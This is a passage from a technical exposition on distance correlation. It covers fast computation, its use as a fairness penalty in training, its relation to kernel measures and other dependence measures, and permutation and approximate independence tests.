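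where D is the sum of all products a_ij b_ij and S is the sum of all products a_i· b_i·. (Changing the divisors to n², n³ and n⁴ gives V.) The program computes each distance when it needs it, adds it to the running sums and discards it. Memory use then grows only in proportion to n, though the time still grows with n². On a laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory, estats took 1.5 seconds for 10,000 observations of two ten-dimensional vectors, compared with 42 seconds for energy. At 20,000 observations energy ran out of memory, while estats could handle 50,000 in 41 seconds. The R package dcortools also saves memory in this way, and Python users have a package called dcor.

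If X and Y are both single numbers, sorting removes the need to visit every pair. Huo and Székely published the first such algorithm, whose running time grows as n log n. *A fast algorithm for computing distance correlation* (Chaudhuri and Hu, 2018) gives a simpler one based on two sorts.

The first sort puts the observations in order of X. The i-th smallest value then has i − 1 observations below it and n − i above it, so the absolute values disappear from its row sum:

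a_i· = (2i − n) X_i + s_n − 2s_i,

where s_i is the sum of the i smallest values. One pass through the sorted list gives all n row sums, and sorting by Y does the same for b_i·.

The sum D is harder to compute because each term is a product of two absolute differences. After sorting the data by X, X_i − X_j is never negative for an earlier observation j, but Y_i − Y_j can have either sign. For each i, the algorithm therefore computes four totals over the earlier observations with a smaller Y: their number, and the sums of their X values, their Y values and their products X_j Y_j. These totals and the ordinary covariance are enough to calculate D.

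A merge sort on Y produces the totals as it runs. It starts with single observations and repeatedly merges neighbouring blocks, each already sorted by Y. If the earlier block has Y values of 3, 5 and 7 and the later one has 4 and 8, the merge shows that 4 exceeds only the 3, while 8 exceeds all three. If the program keeps cumulative sums for the earlier block, it can look up each total in one step instead of adding the terms again. A million observations need about 20 rounds of merging, or roughly 20 million steps, whereas a full distance table would have a trillion entries.

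Chaudhuri and Hu's program took 4 seconds on about a million observations, while Huo and Székely's took 45 seconds on the same computer. Chaudhuri and Hu's method also allows tied values, which are common in attributes such as sex or age in whole years. The earlier algorithm implicitly ruled them out. By 2026, Edelmann could run a test based on an n log n algorithm on a million observations in under half a second.

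The sorting method does not work directly for vectors because they have no single order. Huang and Huo's approximation, which Tsagris and Papadakis implemented, projects X and Y onto random directions, turning each observation into a pair of numbers. It applies the fast algorithm to these numbers, multiplies the result by a known constant and averages over 50 or more random choices of directions. This works because the distance between two projected points, averaged over all directions, is proportional to the original distance. The exact calculation took up to 16 times as long as the approximation with 50 projections, but vectors with more components needed more projections for the same accuracy. Tsagris and Papadakis tested the accuracy only on independent data, so their results do not show how well the approximation measures dependence.

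Another approximation averages over randomly selected groups of four observations. In *On computing and the complexity of computing higher-order U-statistics, exactly* (2025), the package u-stats computed the exact value slightly faster than one version of this approximation, even without parallel processing. Edelmann also suggests rounding the data to m distinct values, which reduces the computation to two m-by-m distance tables and a table of counts. The result is exact if the data already have few distinct values, as with a ten-point risk score and an ethnic group.

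### Small batches

Neural networks usually train on small batches of data, so a dependence penalty has to be computed from each batch. This keeps the n² computation manageable, because one pass through N observations in batches of size n needs about N × n distances instead of N². Huang and Liu (2024), in *Bridging Fairness Gaps*, used V as a penalty and reported that training on CelebA, a collection of face photographs, took 45 minutes 38 seconds with the penalty and 44 minutes 38 seconds without it.

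Accuracy is the greater difficulty. Huang and Liu proved that, for variables whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution (which includes all bounded variables), the probability that V differs from dCov² by more than ε is at most

C/n + n C_ε exp(−√(n/log n)).

Here C and C_ε are positive constants, and C_ε depends on the chosen error ε. Huang and Liu present the result as an approximate guide to the necessary batch size, but they do not give values for the constants, which are needed to calculate it. If C_ε were 1, the second term alone would be 1.27 for a batch of 64, which is useless as a bound on a probability because it exceeds 1. The term would be 0.75 for a batch of 128 and 0.005 for a batch of 1,024.

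The bound also does not separate bias from random noise, although averaging over many batches during training reduces only the noise. Suppose a yes-or-no prediction is positive half the time and is independent of membership of two equally large groups. In batches of 32, V averages about 0.008, which corresponds to a distance correlation of about 0.17, however many batches are averaged. U averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.011 in a single batch and about 0.001 in the mean of 100 independent batches.

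The bias of V is also proportional to m_Y, the average distance between two predictions when Y is the prediction. Training can therefore lower a penalty based on V by making the predictions more alike, even if they are already independent of the protected attribute. U does not have this bias, but its value in a small batch is still mostly noise when the dependence is weak. If all members of a batch belong to the same group, both estimators are zero regardless of the dependence, because every distance in the protected attribute is zero.

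## Which distances work, and how the measure relates to kernels and other dependence measures

The formula for dCov² uses only the distances between observations, so one could apply it to curves or networks, or replace the Euclidean distance with another. Independent variables have a dCov² of zero under any distance. Under some distances, dependent variables can also have a dCov² of zero, and Lyons found the exact condition under which zero implies independence.

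### Strong negative type

Lyons explains the condition with an old puzzle about n red points and n blue points in the plane. Twice the average distance between a red and a blue point is never less than the average distance between two red points plus the average distance between two blue points. (The same-colour averages include the zero distance from each point to itself.)

A distance has negative type if this inequality holds for every choice of points. It then also holds for any two probability distributions P and Q with finite first moments:

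2 E|Z − W| − E|Z − Z′| − E|W − W′| ≥ 0,

where Z and Z′ are independent draws from P, and W and W′ are independent draws from Q. The distance has strong negative type if the left-hand side is zero only when P and Q are the same distribution. Average distances are then enough to tell any two such distributions apart.

Lyons proved that if the distances for X and Y both have strong negative type, dCov² is zero only when X and Y are independent. If the distance for X lacks this property, some dependent pairs have a dCov² of zero, even when Y takes only two values. If it lacks even negative type, dCov² can be negative. According to *Asymptotic Behaviour of the Empirical Distance Covariance for Dependent Data* (2020), Lyons confirmed in later errata that finite first moments are enough for the sample value to converge when the distances have negative type, but left open whether they are enough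 for other distances.

Euclidean distance has strong negative type in any number of dimensions, and so does its infinite-dimensional version, which can compare whole curves. For categories such as ethnic groups, the distance can be set to 0 within a group and 1 between groups. The earlier formula for two yes-or-no variables then extends to any number of categories, with dCov² equal to the sum of the squared differences between each joint probability and the product of the separate probabilities. Pearson's chi-squared statistic divides each squared difference by that product before summing, which gives rare categories more weight.

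The Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences in each coordinate, has negative type but not strong negative type in two or more dimensions. Centring a sum of distances is the same as centring each distance and adding the results, so with this distance

dCov²((X₁, X₂), Y) = dCov²(X₁, Y) + dCov²(X₂, Y).

Under the Manhattan distance, dCov² between (X₁, X₂) and Y is zero whenever Y is independent of X₁ and of X₂ separately, even if Y depends on their combination. Suppose that sex and migration background, each coded 0 or 1, occur in four equally common combinations, and that a model flags exactly the people whose two codes match. It flags half of each sex and half of each background group, so dCov² is zero under the Manhattan distance, even though the two attributes together determine the flag. With the Euclidean distance, dCov² is (2 − √2)/8, or about 0.07.

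Lyons's remedy is to raise the distance to a power between 0 and 1, which turns any distance of negative type into one of strong negative type. The square root of the Manhattan distance therefore works, and in the example it also gives 0.07. According to *Same But Different* (2019), it is still an open problem which relations the measure misses when the distance is not of strong negative type.

Pan and colleagues designed ball covariance for distances that lack this property. For each pair of observations, it draws one ball around the first observation's X value and another around its Y value, each just large enough to reach the second observation. It then compares the share of the population inside both balls with the product of the shares inside each, and averages the squared differences over all pairs. In the example, a ball of radius zero around the combination (0, 0) contains a quarter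 of the people, and one around "flagged" contains half. If X and Y were independent, an eighth of the people would be in both balls, but the true share is a quarter. A ball covariance of zero has been proven to imply independence for every distance that comes from a norm in finitely many dimensions, including the Manhattan distance. For other distances, the proof needs further conditions.

### Two groups and the energy distance

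The left-hand side of the inequality above is the energy distance between P and Q. Székely and Rizzo, and independently Baringhaus and Franz, introduced it in 2004. It gives dCov² a concrete meaning when one variable is binary.

Let A equal 1 for a share p of the population and 0 for the remaining share q = 1 − p. Because A takes only the values 0 and 1, |A − A′| equals (A − A′)², and centring gives

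Δ(A, A′) = −2(A − p)(A′ − p).

As shown earlier, only one of the two distances needs centring, so dCov²(X, A) = E[|X − X′| Δ(A, A′)]. Two random people can fall into the groups in three ways:

- Both have A = 1, with probability p², and (A − p)(A′ − p) is q².
- Both have A = 0, with probability q², and the product is p².
- They come from different groups, with probability 2pq, and the product is −pq.

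Write D₁₁ and D₀₀ for the average distances within the groups and D₁₀ for the average distance between them. Adding the three cases gives

dCov²(X, A) = 2p²q² (2D₁₀ − D₁₁ − D₀₀) = 2p²q² × energy distance.

*Nonpar MANOVA via Independence Testing* (Panda, Shen and colleagues, 2019) proves the sample version, in which p and q are the groups' shares of the sample. The factor of 2 applies when the group codes are one unit apart, so coding the groups 0 and 2 would double dCov².

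In the earlier example, every man pays a premium of 500 euros, while half of women pay 300 and half pay 700. The average distance between a man's premium and a woman's is 200 euros. It is 0 between two men and 200 between two women. The energy distance is therefore 2 × 200 − 0 − 200 = 200 euros, although the average premiums are equal. If the groups are equally large, dCov² is 200/8 = 25.

The factor 2p²q² makes dCov² small when one group is small. It is 0.125 for equal groups, 0.016 when one group makes up 10 per cent of the population and 0.0002 when it makes up 1 per cent. The same difference between two groups therefore counts over 600 times less in the last case than in the first. Distance correlation reduces this effect but does not remove it, because

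dCor²(X, A) = pq × energy distance / √dVar²(X).

Dividing dCov² by 2p²q² recovers the energy distance, which does not depend on the group sizes.

### Distance covariance as a kernel measure

Machine-learning researchers had developed a similar measure separately. A kernel k(x, x′) is a function that scores how similar two observations are, and that behaves mathematically like an inner product. The common Gaussian kernel, exp(−|x − x′|²/(2σ²)), is 1 for identical observations and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly it falls. With a kernel k for X and a kernel l for Y, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion is

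HSIC(X, Y) = E[k(X, X′) l(Y, Y′)] + E[k(X, X′)] E[l(Y, Y′)] − 2 E[k(X, X′) l(Y, Y″)].

This is the distance formula for dCov² with similarities in place of distances. The exact link remained unclear for some years. The usual kernels depend only on the difference x − x′ and correspond to integrable weights on the characteristic functions, but the weight in dCov² is not integrable.

Sejdinovic, Sriperumbudur and colleagues (2013), in *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing*, resolved the question with a kernel that also depends on where the observations lie:

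k(x, x′) = ½ (|x − x₀| + |x′ − x₀| − |x − x′|).

Here x₀ is any fixed point. If x₀ = 0, the similarity of two positive numbers is the smaller of the two, and the similarity of a positive and a negative number is zero. Rearranging the definition gives

|x − x′| = k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′).

Centring removes the first two terms because each involves only one observation. A centred distance is therefore −2 times a centred similarity. The same holds for Y, and multiplying the two factors gives

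dCov²(X, Y) = 4 HSIC(X, Y).

In the three-point example, the three averages in the HSIC formula are 2/9, 8/81 and 4/27. HSIC is therefore 2/9 + 8/81 − 2 × 4/27 = 2/81, and four times this is 8/81, the squared distance covariance found earlier.

Kernels also generate distances. The Gaussian kernel generates the "distance" 2 − 2 exp(−|x − x′|²/(2σ²)), which never exceeds 2. It need not satisfy the triangle inequality, but the theory does not require that. HSIC with Gaussian kernels is thus a distance covariance whose distances level off as points move apart, and in practice the two measures differ mainly in their default settings.

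The Gaussian kernel has a bandwidth, which Panda and colleagues' software sets to the median distance between observations. Distance covariance has no bandwidth to set, and Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Fair Learning*, give this as one reason for using it as a penalty. It still involves a choice, though, because the distances can be raised to a power other than 1. Sejdinovic and colleagues found that this exponent acts much like a bandwidth, with smaller exponents picking up finer patterns. In their two independence experiments, plain distances did better than the Gaussian kernel in one and worse in the other, while an exponent of 1/3 did better than both in each.

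Distance covariance also depends on the units of the data. Recording the premiums in cents instead of euros multiplies dCov² by 100, so a penalty weight λ chosen for euros would be far too large. HSIC with a median bandwidth does not change, because the bandwidth scales with the data. Distance correlation does not change either.

Large values influence distance covariance more than they would with a Gaussian "distance", because ordinary distances grow without limit. Suppose that everyone in two groups has the value 0, and then 1 per cent of one group moves to 10,000. The energy distance becomes 2 × 0.01² × 10,000 = 2, the same as if the whole group had moved to 1. With the Gaussian "distance" and a bandwidth fixed at 1, the result is 0.0004 when 1 per cent moves to 10,000 and 1.57 when the whole group moves to 1. Whether this sensitivity to large values is a fault depends on the application,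 since a few enormous premiums may matter a lot.

Replacing the data with ranks limits the influence of large values. *Multivariate Rank-based Distribution-free Nonparametric Testing using Measure Transportation* (2019) extends ranks to vectors and shows that this rank distance covariance still characterises independence. But ranks change in jumps, so gradient descent cannot use them directly.

### Other measures of dependence

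Several other measures are also zero exactly when X and Y are independent. They differ in what an analyst must approximate to compute them and in what their size means.

Mutual information is the average of log[f(X, Y)/(f(X) f(Y))], where f denotes the joint or separate probability densities (or probabilities, for categories). With logarithms to base 2, it is the average number of bits by which learning one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. A table of counts is enough to estimate it for categories, but continuous variables require estimating the densities or their ratio, which is difficult in high dimensions. Mutual information is infinite when one continuous variable is an exact smooth function of the other, such as Y = X².

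Rényi information generalises mutual information by adding an order α, which controls how much weight the largest density ratios receive. It equals

1/(α − 1) × log E[(f(X, Y)/(f(X) f(Y)))^(α − 1)],

and approaches mutual information as α approaches 1. It requires the same density estimates.

Hirschfeld–Gebelein–Rényi (HGR) maximal correlation is the largest Pearson correlation between any transformations g(X) and h(Y), and it lies between 0 and 1. Kagan and Székely (2019) point out in *Calibrating dependence between random elements* that, unlike distance correlation, it never falls when a component is added to either variable. Estimating it from a sample requires restricting the transformations, for example to functions that a neural network can represent. Otherwise, if all the X values and all the Y values are distinct, some pair of transformations matches them perfectly, and the sample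 maximum is 1 even for independent variables.

Cauchy–Schwarz divergence compares two densities f and g:

−log[ (∫ f g)² / (∫ f² ∫ g²) ].

The divergence is zero only when f and g are the same, and infinite when they do not overlap. It measures dependence if f is the joint density and g is the product of the marginal densities. *Fairness via Independence* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the distributions of predictions in two groups. It estimates the divergence from average Gaussian similarities within and between the groups, which again requires a bandwidth.

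Liu and colleagues argue for this divergence partly because, for normal distributions, it never exceeds the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is used to define mutual information. This is weak support for using it as a penalty, because half the Kullback–Leibler divergence satisfies the same bound, and using that would only be equivalent to halving λ.

Two examples show how differently the measures behave. The first is the three-point example, where X determines Y. In the second, X and Y are each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Both are below 0.01 in 1 per cent of cases and above it in the rest, and within each of these two groups they are independent.

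| Measure | What one must approximate | Three-point example | Rare shared event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance correlation | Nothing beyond sample averages | 0.56 | 0.03 |
| Mutual information | Densities, unless the data are categorical | 0.92 bits | 0.08 bits |
| Rényi information, α = 2 | Densities, unless the data are categorical | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| HGR maximal correlation | The best pair of transformations | 1 | 1 |
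| Cauchy–Schwarz divergence (natural logarithm) | Densities, usually with a bandwidth | 0.59 | 0.69 |

HGR is 1 in the second example because X is below 0.01 exactly when Y is. Distance correlation and mutual information are small because few cases fall below 0.01. An auditor looking for any group that a prediction identifies with certainty would prefer HGR, while one interested in the typical case would prefer distance correlation or mutual information.

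### What the size of a distance correlation means

In 2011 Reshef and colleagues argued that a dependence measure should give similar scores to equally noisy relations of different shapes, which distance correlation does not do. If X is uniform between −1 and 1, the exact relation Y = X² has a distance correlation of 0.49. Jointly normal X and Y with a Pearson correlation of 0.54 have the same distance correlation, although a straight line then explains only 29 per cent of the variance in Y.

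The problem is worse for finely patterned relations. One of Sejdinovic and colleagues' experiments used variables between −π and π with a joint density proportional to 1 + sin(ℓx) sin(ℓy), where ℓ is a whole number. Raising ℓ repeats the same pattern of dense and sparse patches at a smaller scale. HGR stays at 0.5 and mutual information at about 0.21 bits for every ℓ, but distance correlation is 0.36/ℓ², so it falls from 0.36 at ℓ = 1 to 0.09 at ℓ = 2 and 0.04 at ℓ = 3.

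This does not invalidate a hypothesis test's p-value, which is calculated assuming independence, but it can reduce the test's power against fine patterns. A common scale also has a drawback, since HGR is 1 for every exact relation but also for the rare shared event. Giving broad trends more weight can be reasonable. A premium that rises steadily with age separates the young from the old, whereas one that alternates between even and odd ages is, on average, almost the same for both groups.

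The objection is stronger when someone uses the number itself as a measure of fairness. A limit such as "distance correlation below 0.1" allows different amounts of dependence for a U-shaped relation with age than for a straight-line one. Training can also lower a penalty by making the dependence vary on a finer scale instead of weakening it. Comparisons are safest between models that predict the same outcome for the same population and attribute, and when they include a plot of the predictions against the attribute. For a yes-or-no attribute, the energy distance is easier to interpret because it is in the units of the prediction and does not depend on the group sizes.

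## Testing whether two variables are independent

V is almost always positive, even for independent variables, so a test needs a threshold above which chance is no longer a plausible explanation. Under independence, V shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n as the sample grows, and nV converges to a fixed distribution, which Székely and colleagues derived in 2007. That distribution depends on the distributions of X and Y, which analysts seldom know, and most of the methods below work around this problem.

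### The distribution under independence

The limit is easiest to understand after splitting the centred distance for X into simple patterns:

−Δ(x, x′) = u₁ g₁(x) g₁(x′) + u₂ g₂(x) g₂(x′) + …

Each g_i(X) has average zero and variance 1, and no two of them are correlated. The weights u_i are positive and add up to m_X, the average distance between two draws of X. Splitting the centred distance for Y in the same way, with weights v_j and patterns h_j, gives

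dCov²(X, Y) = Σ u_i v_j Cov(g_i(X), h_j(Y))².

dCov² is therefore a weighted sum of ordinary squared covariances, one for each pair of patterns. V has nearly the same form, with sample covariances in place of population ones. If X and Y are independent, every population covariance is zero, and √n times each sample covariance approaches a standard normal variable Z_ij. For variables with finite first moments,

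nV → Σ u_i v_j Z_ij²,

where the Z_ij are independent. For the bias-corrected estimator, nU has the same limit with Z_ij² − 1 in place of Z_ij².

The limit of nV has mean m_X m_Y, so dividing nV by the product of the two average distances in the sample gives a statistic whose limiting mean is 1 for all variables. The upper tail of its limiting distribution still depends on the weights.

- A yes-or-no variable has only one pattern. For two such variables the limit is a single squared normal, Z², which exceeds 3.84 in 5 per cent of samples.
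- A variable spread evenly between 0 and 1 has infinitely many patterns, g_k(x) = √2 cos(kπx), with weights 2/(k²π²). For two such variables the largest product of weights makes up only 37 per cent of the total. The many smaller terms partly average out, and the statistic exceeds about 2.1 in 5 per cent of samples.

The test would reject independence far too often if it used a threshold of 2.1 for the yes-or-no variables, and far too rarely if it used 3.84 for the evenly spread ones.

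If X and Y are dependent, V approaches a positive number and nV grows without limit. Provided the first moments are finite, a test that rejects independence for large nV will therefore detect any fixed dependence given enough observations, though this result does not establish how many are needed.

### The permutation test

Shuffling the data gives a reference distribution without any knowledge of the weights.

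1. Compute V, or the sample distance correlation, from the data.
2. Shuffle the Y values at random among the observations, leaving the X values in place, and compute the statistic again. If Y is a vector, move each vector as a whole.
3. Repeat the second step R times.
4. Count the shuffled values that are at least as large as the original one. If there are K of them, the p-value is (K + 1)/(R + 1).

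Shuffling changes neither distance variance, so dCov² and dCor give the same p-value.

If X and Y are independent and the observations are independent draws from one population, every pairing of the observed X values with the observed Y values was equally likely. The original data set is then one more random pairing, so its statistic is equally likely to take any rank among the R + 1 values. With 199 shuffles, it ranks among the top 10 of 200 with probability 10/200, which makes the test's false-positive rate exactly 5 per cent. Ties can only lower this rate. The argument holds at every sample size and for every distribution, including those without a mean.

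Adding 1 to both counts includes the original pairing. *The Chi-Square Test of Distance Correlation* (Shen, Panda and Vogelstein, 2019) describes a version without the added 1s, which divides the number of larger shuffled values by R. With 100 shuffles, that version returns a p-value of zero for about 1 per cent of independent samples.

Székely and colleagues checked the false-positive rate of the distance covariance test on 10,000 simulated data sets for each of 24 combinations of distribution and sample size. X and Y were independent vectors of five components, with 25 to 100 observations per sample, and the test used 250 to 400 shuffles. At a nominal level of 10 per cent, it wrongly rejected independence between 9.6 and 10.7 per cent of the time. The classical likelihood ratio test, which assumes normal data, did so 24 to 31 per cent of the time when the components followed a Cauchy distribution.

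Shuffling adds computing time. A program has to centre the distance tables only once, because shuffling Y just reorders the rows and columns of its table. But each shuffle still takes about n² multiplications, so 999 shuffles of 10,000 observations need about 100 billion. The sorting algorithms make the test much faster when each variable is a single number. *On independence testing using the (partial) distance correlation* (Kontemeniotis, Vargiakakis and Tsagris, 2025) reports that a test with 499 shuffles on 50,000 pairs of numbers took 8.9 seconds on a laptop, compared with 0.013 seconds for computing the distance correlation once.

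Very small p-values require many shuffles, because the smallest possible p-value with R shuffles is 1/(R + 1). Geneticists who test huge numbers of associations need strict thresholds, and a p-value of 0.00005 requires at least 19,999 shuffles per test.

### Cheaper approximations

In 2007 Székely and colleagues also offered a test that needs no shuffling. It rejects independence at level α if

nV / (product of the two average sample distances) > z²,

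where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α/2. At the 5 per cent level, z² is 3.84, the threshold for two yes-or-no variables. They proved that no other weights give a higher limiting false-positive rate, as long as α is at most 0.215. The test is therefore safe in large samples for all variables with finite first moments, but it gives up a great deal of power whenever the true threshold is lower. Edelmann simulated 10 million samples of 500 observations of two independent normal variables. The test rejected only about 0.1 per cent of them at a nominal 5 per cent.

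Székely and Rizzo's t-test of 2013 starts from the opposite extreme, in which X and Y are both long vectors. Let C be the bias-corrected distance correlation, which estimates dCor², and let M = n(n − 3)/2. The test computes

T = √(M − 1) × C / √(1 − C²)

and compares it with a t-distribution with M − 1 degrees of freedom. With 30 observations there are 404 degrees of freedom, and the test rejects at the 5 per cent level when C exceeds about 0.08. The justification assumes that the components of each vector are interchangeable and that their number grows without limit. No single weight then dominates, and a sum of many small independent terms is close to normal.

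When the variables have few dimensions, the t-test rejects independence too often. For two independent yes-or-no variables, nC is distributed approximately as Z² − 1 in large samples, where n is the sample size, C is the bias-corrected distance correlation and Z is a standard normal variable. The t-test rejects when nC exceeds about 2.33, which happens with probability 6.8 per cent instead of the intended 5. Shen and colleagues put the test's actual false-positive rate at the 5 per cent level between 5 and 7 per cent.

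Their own chi-square test makes the error fall on the other side. They noticed that, under independence, nC has a limiting average of 0 and a limiting variance of 2 for all distributions. The variable Z² − 1 has the same average and variance, and its upper tail is the heaviest that the weights allow, at least for small enough α. The test therefore uses

p-value = P(Z² − 1 > nC),

and rejects at the 5 per cent level if nC exceeds 2.84. With 100 observations, this means C above 0.028, or a dCor of roughly 0.17. The calculation takes no longer than computing C itself.

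The chi-square test loses some power in high dimensions, where nC is close to a normal variable with variance 2 and exceeds the threshold of 2.84 only 2.2 per cent of the time. The loss is slight in one dimension, because a single weight is usually much larger than the rest. Shen and colleagues proved that the test is valid for sufficiently large samples and small α, and recommend it for at least 20 observations and levels up to 5 per cent. Edelmann's simulations roughly support this limit, with false-positive rates of 7.2 per cent at 10 observations, 5.6 per cent at 20 and 5.0 per cent at 50.

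Shen and colleagues also compared the tests on 318 peptides (protein fragments) in blood samples, to find which were associated with pancreatic cancer. The permutation test took 150 seconds and the chi-square test 0.3 seconds. Of the peptides that the permutation test did not flag, the chi-square test also did not flag 98 per cent, compared with only 68 per cent for the t-test.

Heavy tails affect the chi-square test more than the permutation test. Kontemeniotis and colleagues simulated 15 pairs of independent variables, and the permutation test's rejection rate stayed close to the nominal 5 per cent for all of them. When one variable was Cauchy and the other a mixture of two skewed, heavy-tailed distributions, the chi-square test rejected only 2.1 to 3.1 per cent of samples with 200 or more observations. The Cauchy distribution has no mean, so the limit theory does not cover it.

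A more direct method estimates the weights u_i and v_j as the eigenvalues of the sample's two centred distance matrices, then calculates the limiting distribution from them. Edelmann proved in 2026 that the resulting false-positive rate converges to the nominal level. Another shortcut, the gamma approximation, fits a gamma distribution with the right average and variance. The table gives the false-positive rates from the simulation with 500 observations, divided by the nominal level, so 1 is ideal.

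| Test | Level 5% | Level 0.05% | Level 0.005% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound of 2007 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Chi-square | 0.93 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| Gamma approximation | 1.08 | 7.19 | 22.39 |
| Estimated weights | 1.01 | 0.97 | 0.89 |

All but the first are adequate at the usual 5 per cent level. At strict levels, the gamma approximation produces many false positives, while the chi-square test produces fewer than the level allows. Estimating all the weights took over three hours for 32,000 observations, but using only the 100 largest for each variable cut this to just under three minutes. The method becomes inaccurate below about 50 observations, where Edelmann recommends permutation, which is also fast for samples that small.

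### Which relations the test detects

A test's power depends on the shape of the relation between X and Y and can't be judged from its false-positive rate. Székely and colleagues compared the permutation test with the likelihood ratio test and two tests that use ranks and signs. X and Y again had five components, each simulation used 10,000 data sets, and the significance level was 10 per cent.

- When X and Y were jointly normal, with a correlation of 0.1 between every component of X and every component of Y, the likelihood ratio test was the most powerful, as theory predicts. The distance covariance test came close to it.
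- When each component of Y was the matching component of X multiplied by independent normal noise, X affected the spread of Y but not its average. The distance covariance test was clearly the most powerful, and the rank and sign tests did not improve as the sample grew.
- When each component of Y was log(X²) for the matching component of X, the distance covariance test had high power, and none of the others did well.

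The inventors chose these examples, and all of them involve smooth relations with at most one turning point or a simple change in spread.

The sample size the test needs depends on the shape of the dependence, and it can be estimated roughly. When X and Y are dependent, C averages about dCor², so nC reaches the chi-square test's threshold at around n = 2.84/dCor². The test has moderate power near this sample size and little power far below it.

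| Relation | dCor | Observations needed, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Normal variables with Pearson correlation 0.5 | 0.45 | 14 |
| Y = X², with X uniform between −1 and 1 | 0.49 | 12 |
| Points spread evenly around a circle | 0.20 | 74 |
| Density proportional to 1 + sin(x) sin(y) | 0.36 | 22 |
| Density proportional to 1 + sin(2x) sin(2y) | 0.09 | 350 |
| Density proportional to 1 + sin(3x) sin(3y) | 0.04 | 1,800 |

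A person looking at a scatterplot would recognise a perfect circle from far fewer than 74 points. In the last three rows, the sample size needed grows with the fourth power of the frequency.

For variables spread evenly between 0 and 1, the test gives the pattern cos(kπx) a weight proportional to 1/k². A covariance between the tenth pattern of X and the tenth pattern of Y therefore counts only 1/10,000 as much as an equal covariance between the first patterns. The first pattern, cos(πx), falls steadily across the range, so the test works best when Y mostly rises or mostly falls with X.

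Comparisons with other dependence measures lead to the same conclusion. The main alternative in the early debate was the maximal information coefficient (MIC), which Reshef and colleagues proposed in 2011. It lays grids of many sizes over a scatterplot and computes the mutual information between the rows and columns of each grid. It then divides each result by the logarithm of the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller, and keeps the largest value.

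Simon and Tibshirani (2014), in *Comment on "Detecting Novel Associations In Large Data Sets"*, simulated eight relations with increasing noise and estimated power from 500 simulations. Distance correlation was more powerful than MIC for every relation except a high-frequency sine wave. Pearson's correlation was also more powerful than MIC for a straight line. Simon and Tibshirani concluded that treating all shapes alike gives a measure low power in important cases, and they recommended distance correlation for general use.

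Reshef, Reshef and colleagues (2015) replied with a larger comparison in *An Empirical Study of Leading Measures of Dependence*. They pointed out that the earlier comparison had used MIC's default setting, which its developers had chosen to give equally noisy relations similar scores, not for power. They tuned every method that had a setting and, using the same eight relations, drew 1,000 samples of 500 observations at each of 100 noise levels. They measured noise by R², the share of Y's variance that the noiseless curve explains.

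Distance correlation's rank among the 12 methods depended on the measure of power. It ranked third on power averaged over a range of noise levels, but tenth on the R² needed for the test to succeed half the time, averaged over the eight relations. Two relations caused most of this difference. On the second measure, distance correlation rose to ninth without the high-frequency sine wave, and to third without the circle as well.

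The best methods overall were TICe, which adds up the scores from many grids instead of keeping the largest, and S^DDP, a similar statistic by Heller and Gorfine. Reshef and colleagues developed TICe themselves, and the ranking depends on which eight relations they tested. Their worst-case result is harder to dismiss. To detect every relation at least half the time, distance correlation needed an R² about ten times higher than TICe did, because it could detect a sine wave that often only when there was almost no noise.

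The choice of test may matter less on real data. Reshef and colleagues cite a gene-expression analysis in which a statistic related to S^DDP found 3,312 significant relations. Distance correlation applied to ranks found 2,845 of them and 44 others, and Pearson's correlation applied to ranks found 2,445. Most of the relations evidently had a general upward or downward trend. An analyst who expects fast oscillation can use a grid-based test or raise the distances to a power below 1.

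### Vectors with many components

A more serious criticism concerns long vectors. *Asymptotic Distributions of High-Dimensional Distance Correlation Inference* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2019) reports a proof by Zhu and colleagues (2020) that sample distance covariance can miss nonlinear dependence when both vectors are very long compared with the sample size, because it then measures only linear dependence between their components.

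The cause is the same as for the upward bias of V in long vectors: if the components are at most weakly dependent on each other, all distances are nearly equal. Write τ_X² for the average of |X − X′|². The distance is then close to its straight-line approximation around τ_X:

|X − X′| ≈ τ_X + (|X − X′|² − τ_X²)/(2τ_X).

Centring removes everything that involves only one of the two draws. With μ_X for the average of X, what remains is −(X − μ_X)·(X′ − μ_X)/τ_X. The same holds for Y, and multiplying the two and averaging gives

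dCov²(X, Y) ≈ 1/(τ_X τ_Y) × Σ Cov(X_j, Y_k)²,

where the sum runs over all pairs of components. Only ordinary covariances appear in it.

Suppose X has a thousand independent standard normal components and each component of Y is the square of the matching component of X. Every covariance in the sum is zero, although X determines Y. The population dCov² is still positive because it includes smaller terms that the approximation leaves out, but those terms are too small to distinguish from noise in a sample of moderate size.

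Zhu and colleagues proposed computing dCov²(X_j, Y_k) for each pair of components and summing the results. The sum responds to nonlinear dependence between single components, which solves the problem in this example. However, it equals dCov² under the Manhattan distance, so it also misses dependence that appears only in combinations of components, as in the earlier example of sex and migration background.

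Gao and colleagues answered that the loss of sensitivity arises in extreme dimensions. They studied a case in which X and Y are dependent, but every Pearson correlation between a component of X and a component of Y is zero. They proved that the power of the ordinary distance correlation test still approaches 1, provided that the number of components grows more slowly than √n. In one of their simulations, where the dependence went far beyond single pairs of components, the test that sums over pairs was less powerful than the ordinary test.

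The two results are compatible because they apply to vectors of very different sizes. The negative result requires the number of components in both vectors to grow faster than n², and the positive one requires it to grow more slowly than √n. With 100 observations, these conditions suggest far more than 10,000 components for the negative result and far fewer than 10 for the positive one, although limit theorems do not set exact boundaries. Gao and colleagues describe the range in between as largely open. The problem does not arise when testing a single prediction against a few protected attributes, but it may when both vectors have several hundred components.

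Gao and colleagues also strengthened the theoretical basis for the t-test by showing that √(n(n − 1)/2) × C is approximately standard normal under independence when n and the total number of components are both large, whatever the ratio between them. Only one of the two vectors needs to have many components, and the approximation can improve as the dimension rises. High dimension therefore makes the false-positive rate easier to control, although it also makes nonlinear dependence harder to detect.

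### Observations that depend on each other

All these tests assume that the observations are independent draws. Time series usually violate this assumption, because each value resembles the one before it. Shuffling destroys that resemblance, so the test statistic varies less across shuffles than it would by chance between two unrelated time series, and the test rejects independence too often.

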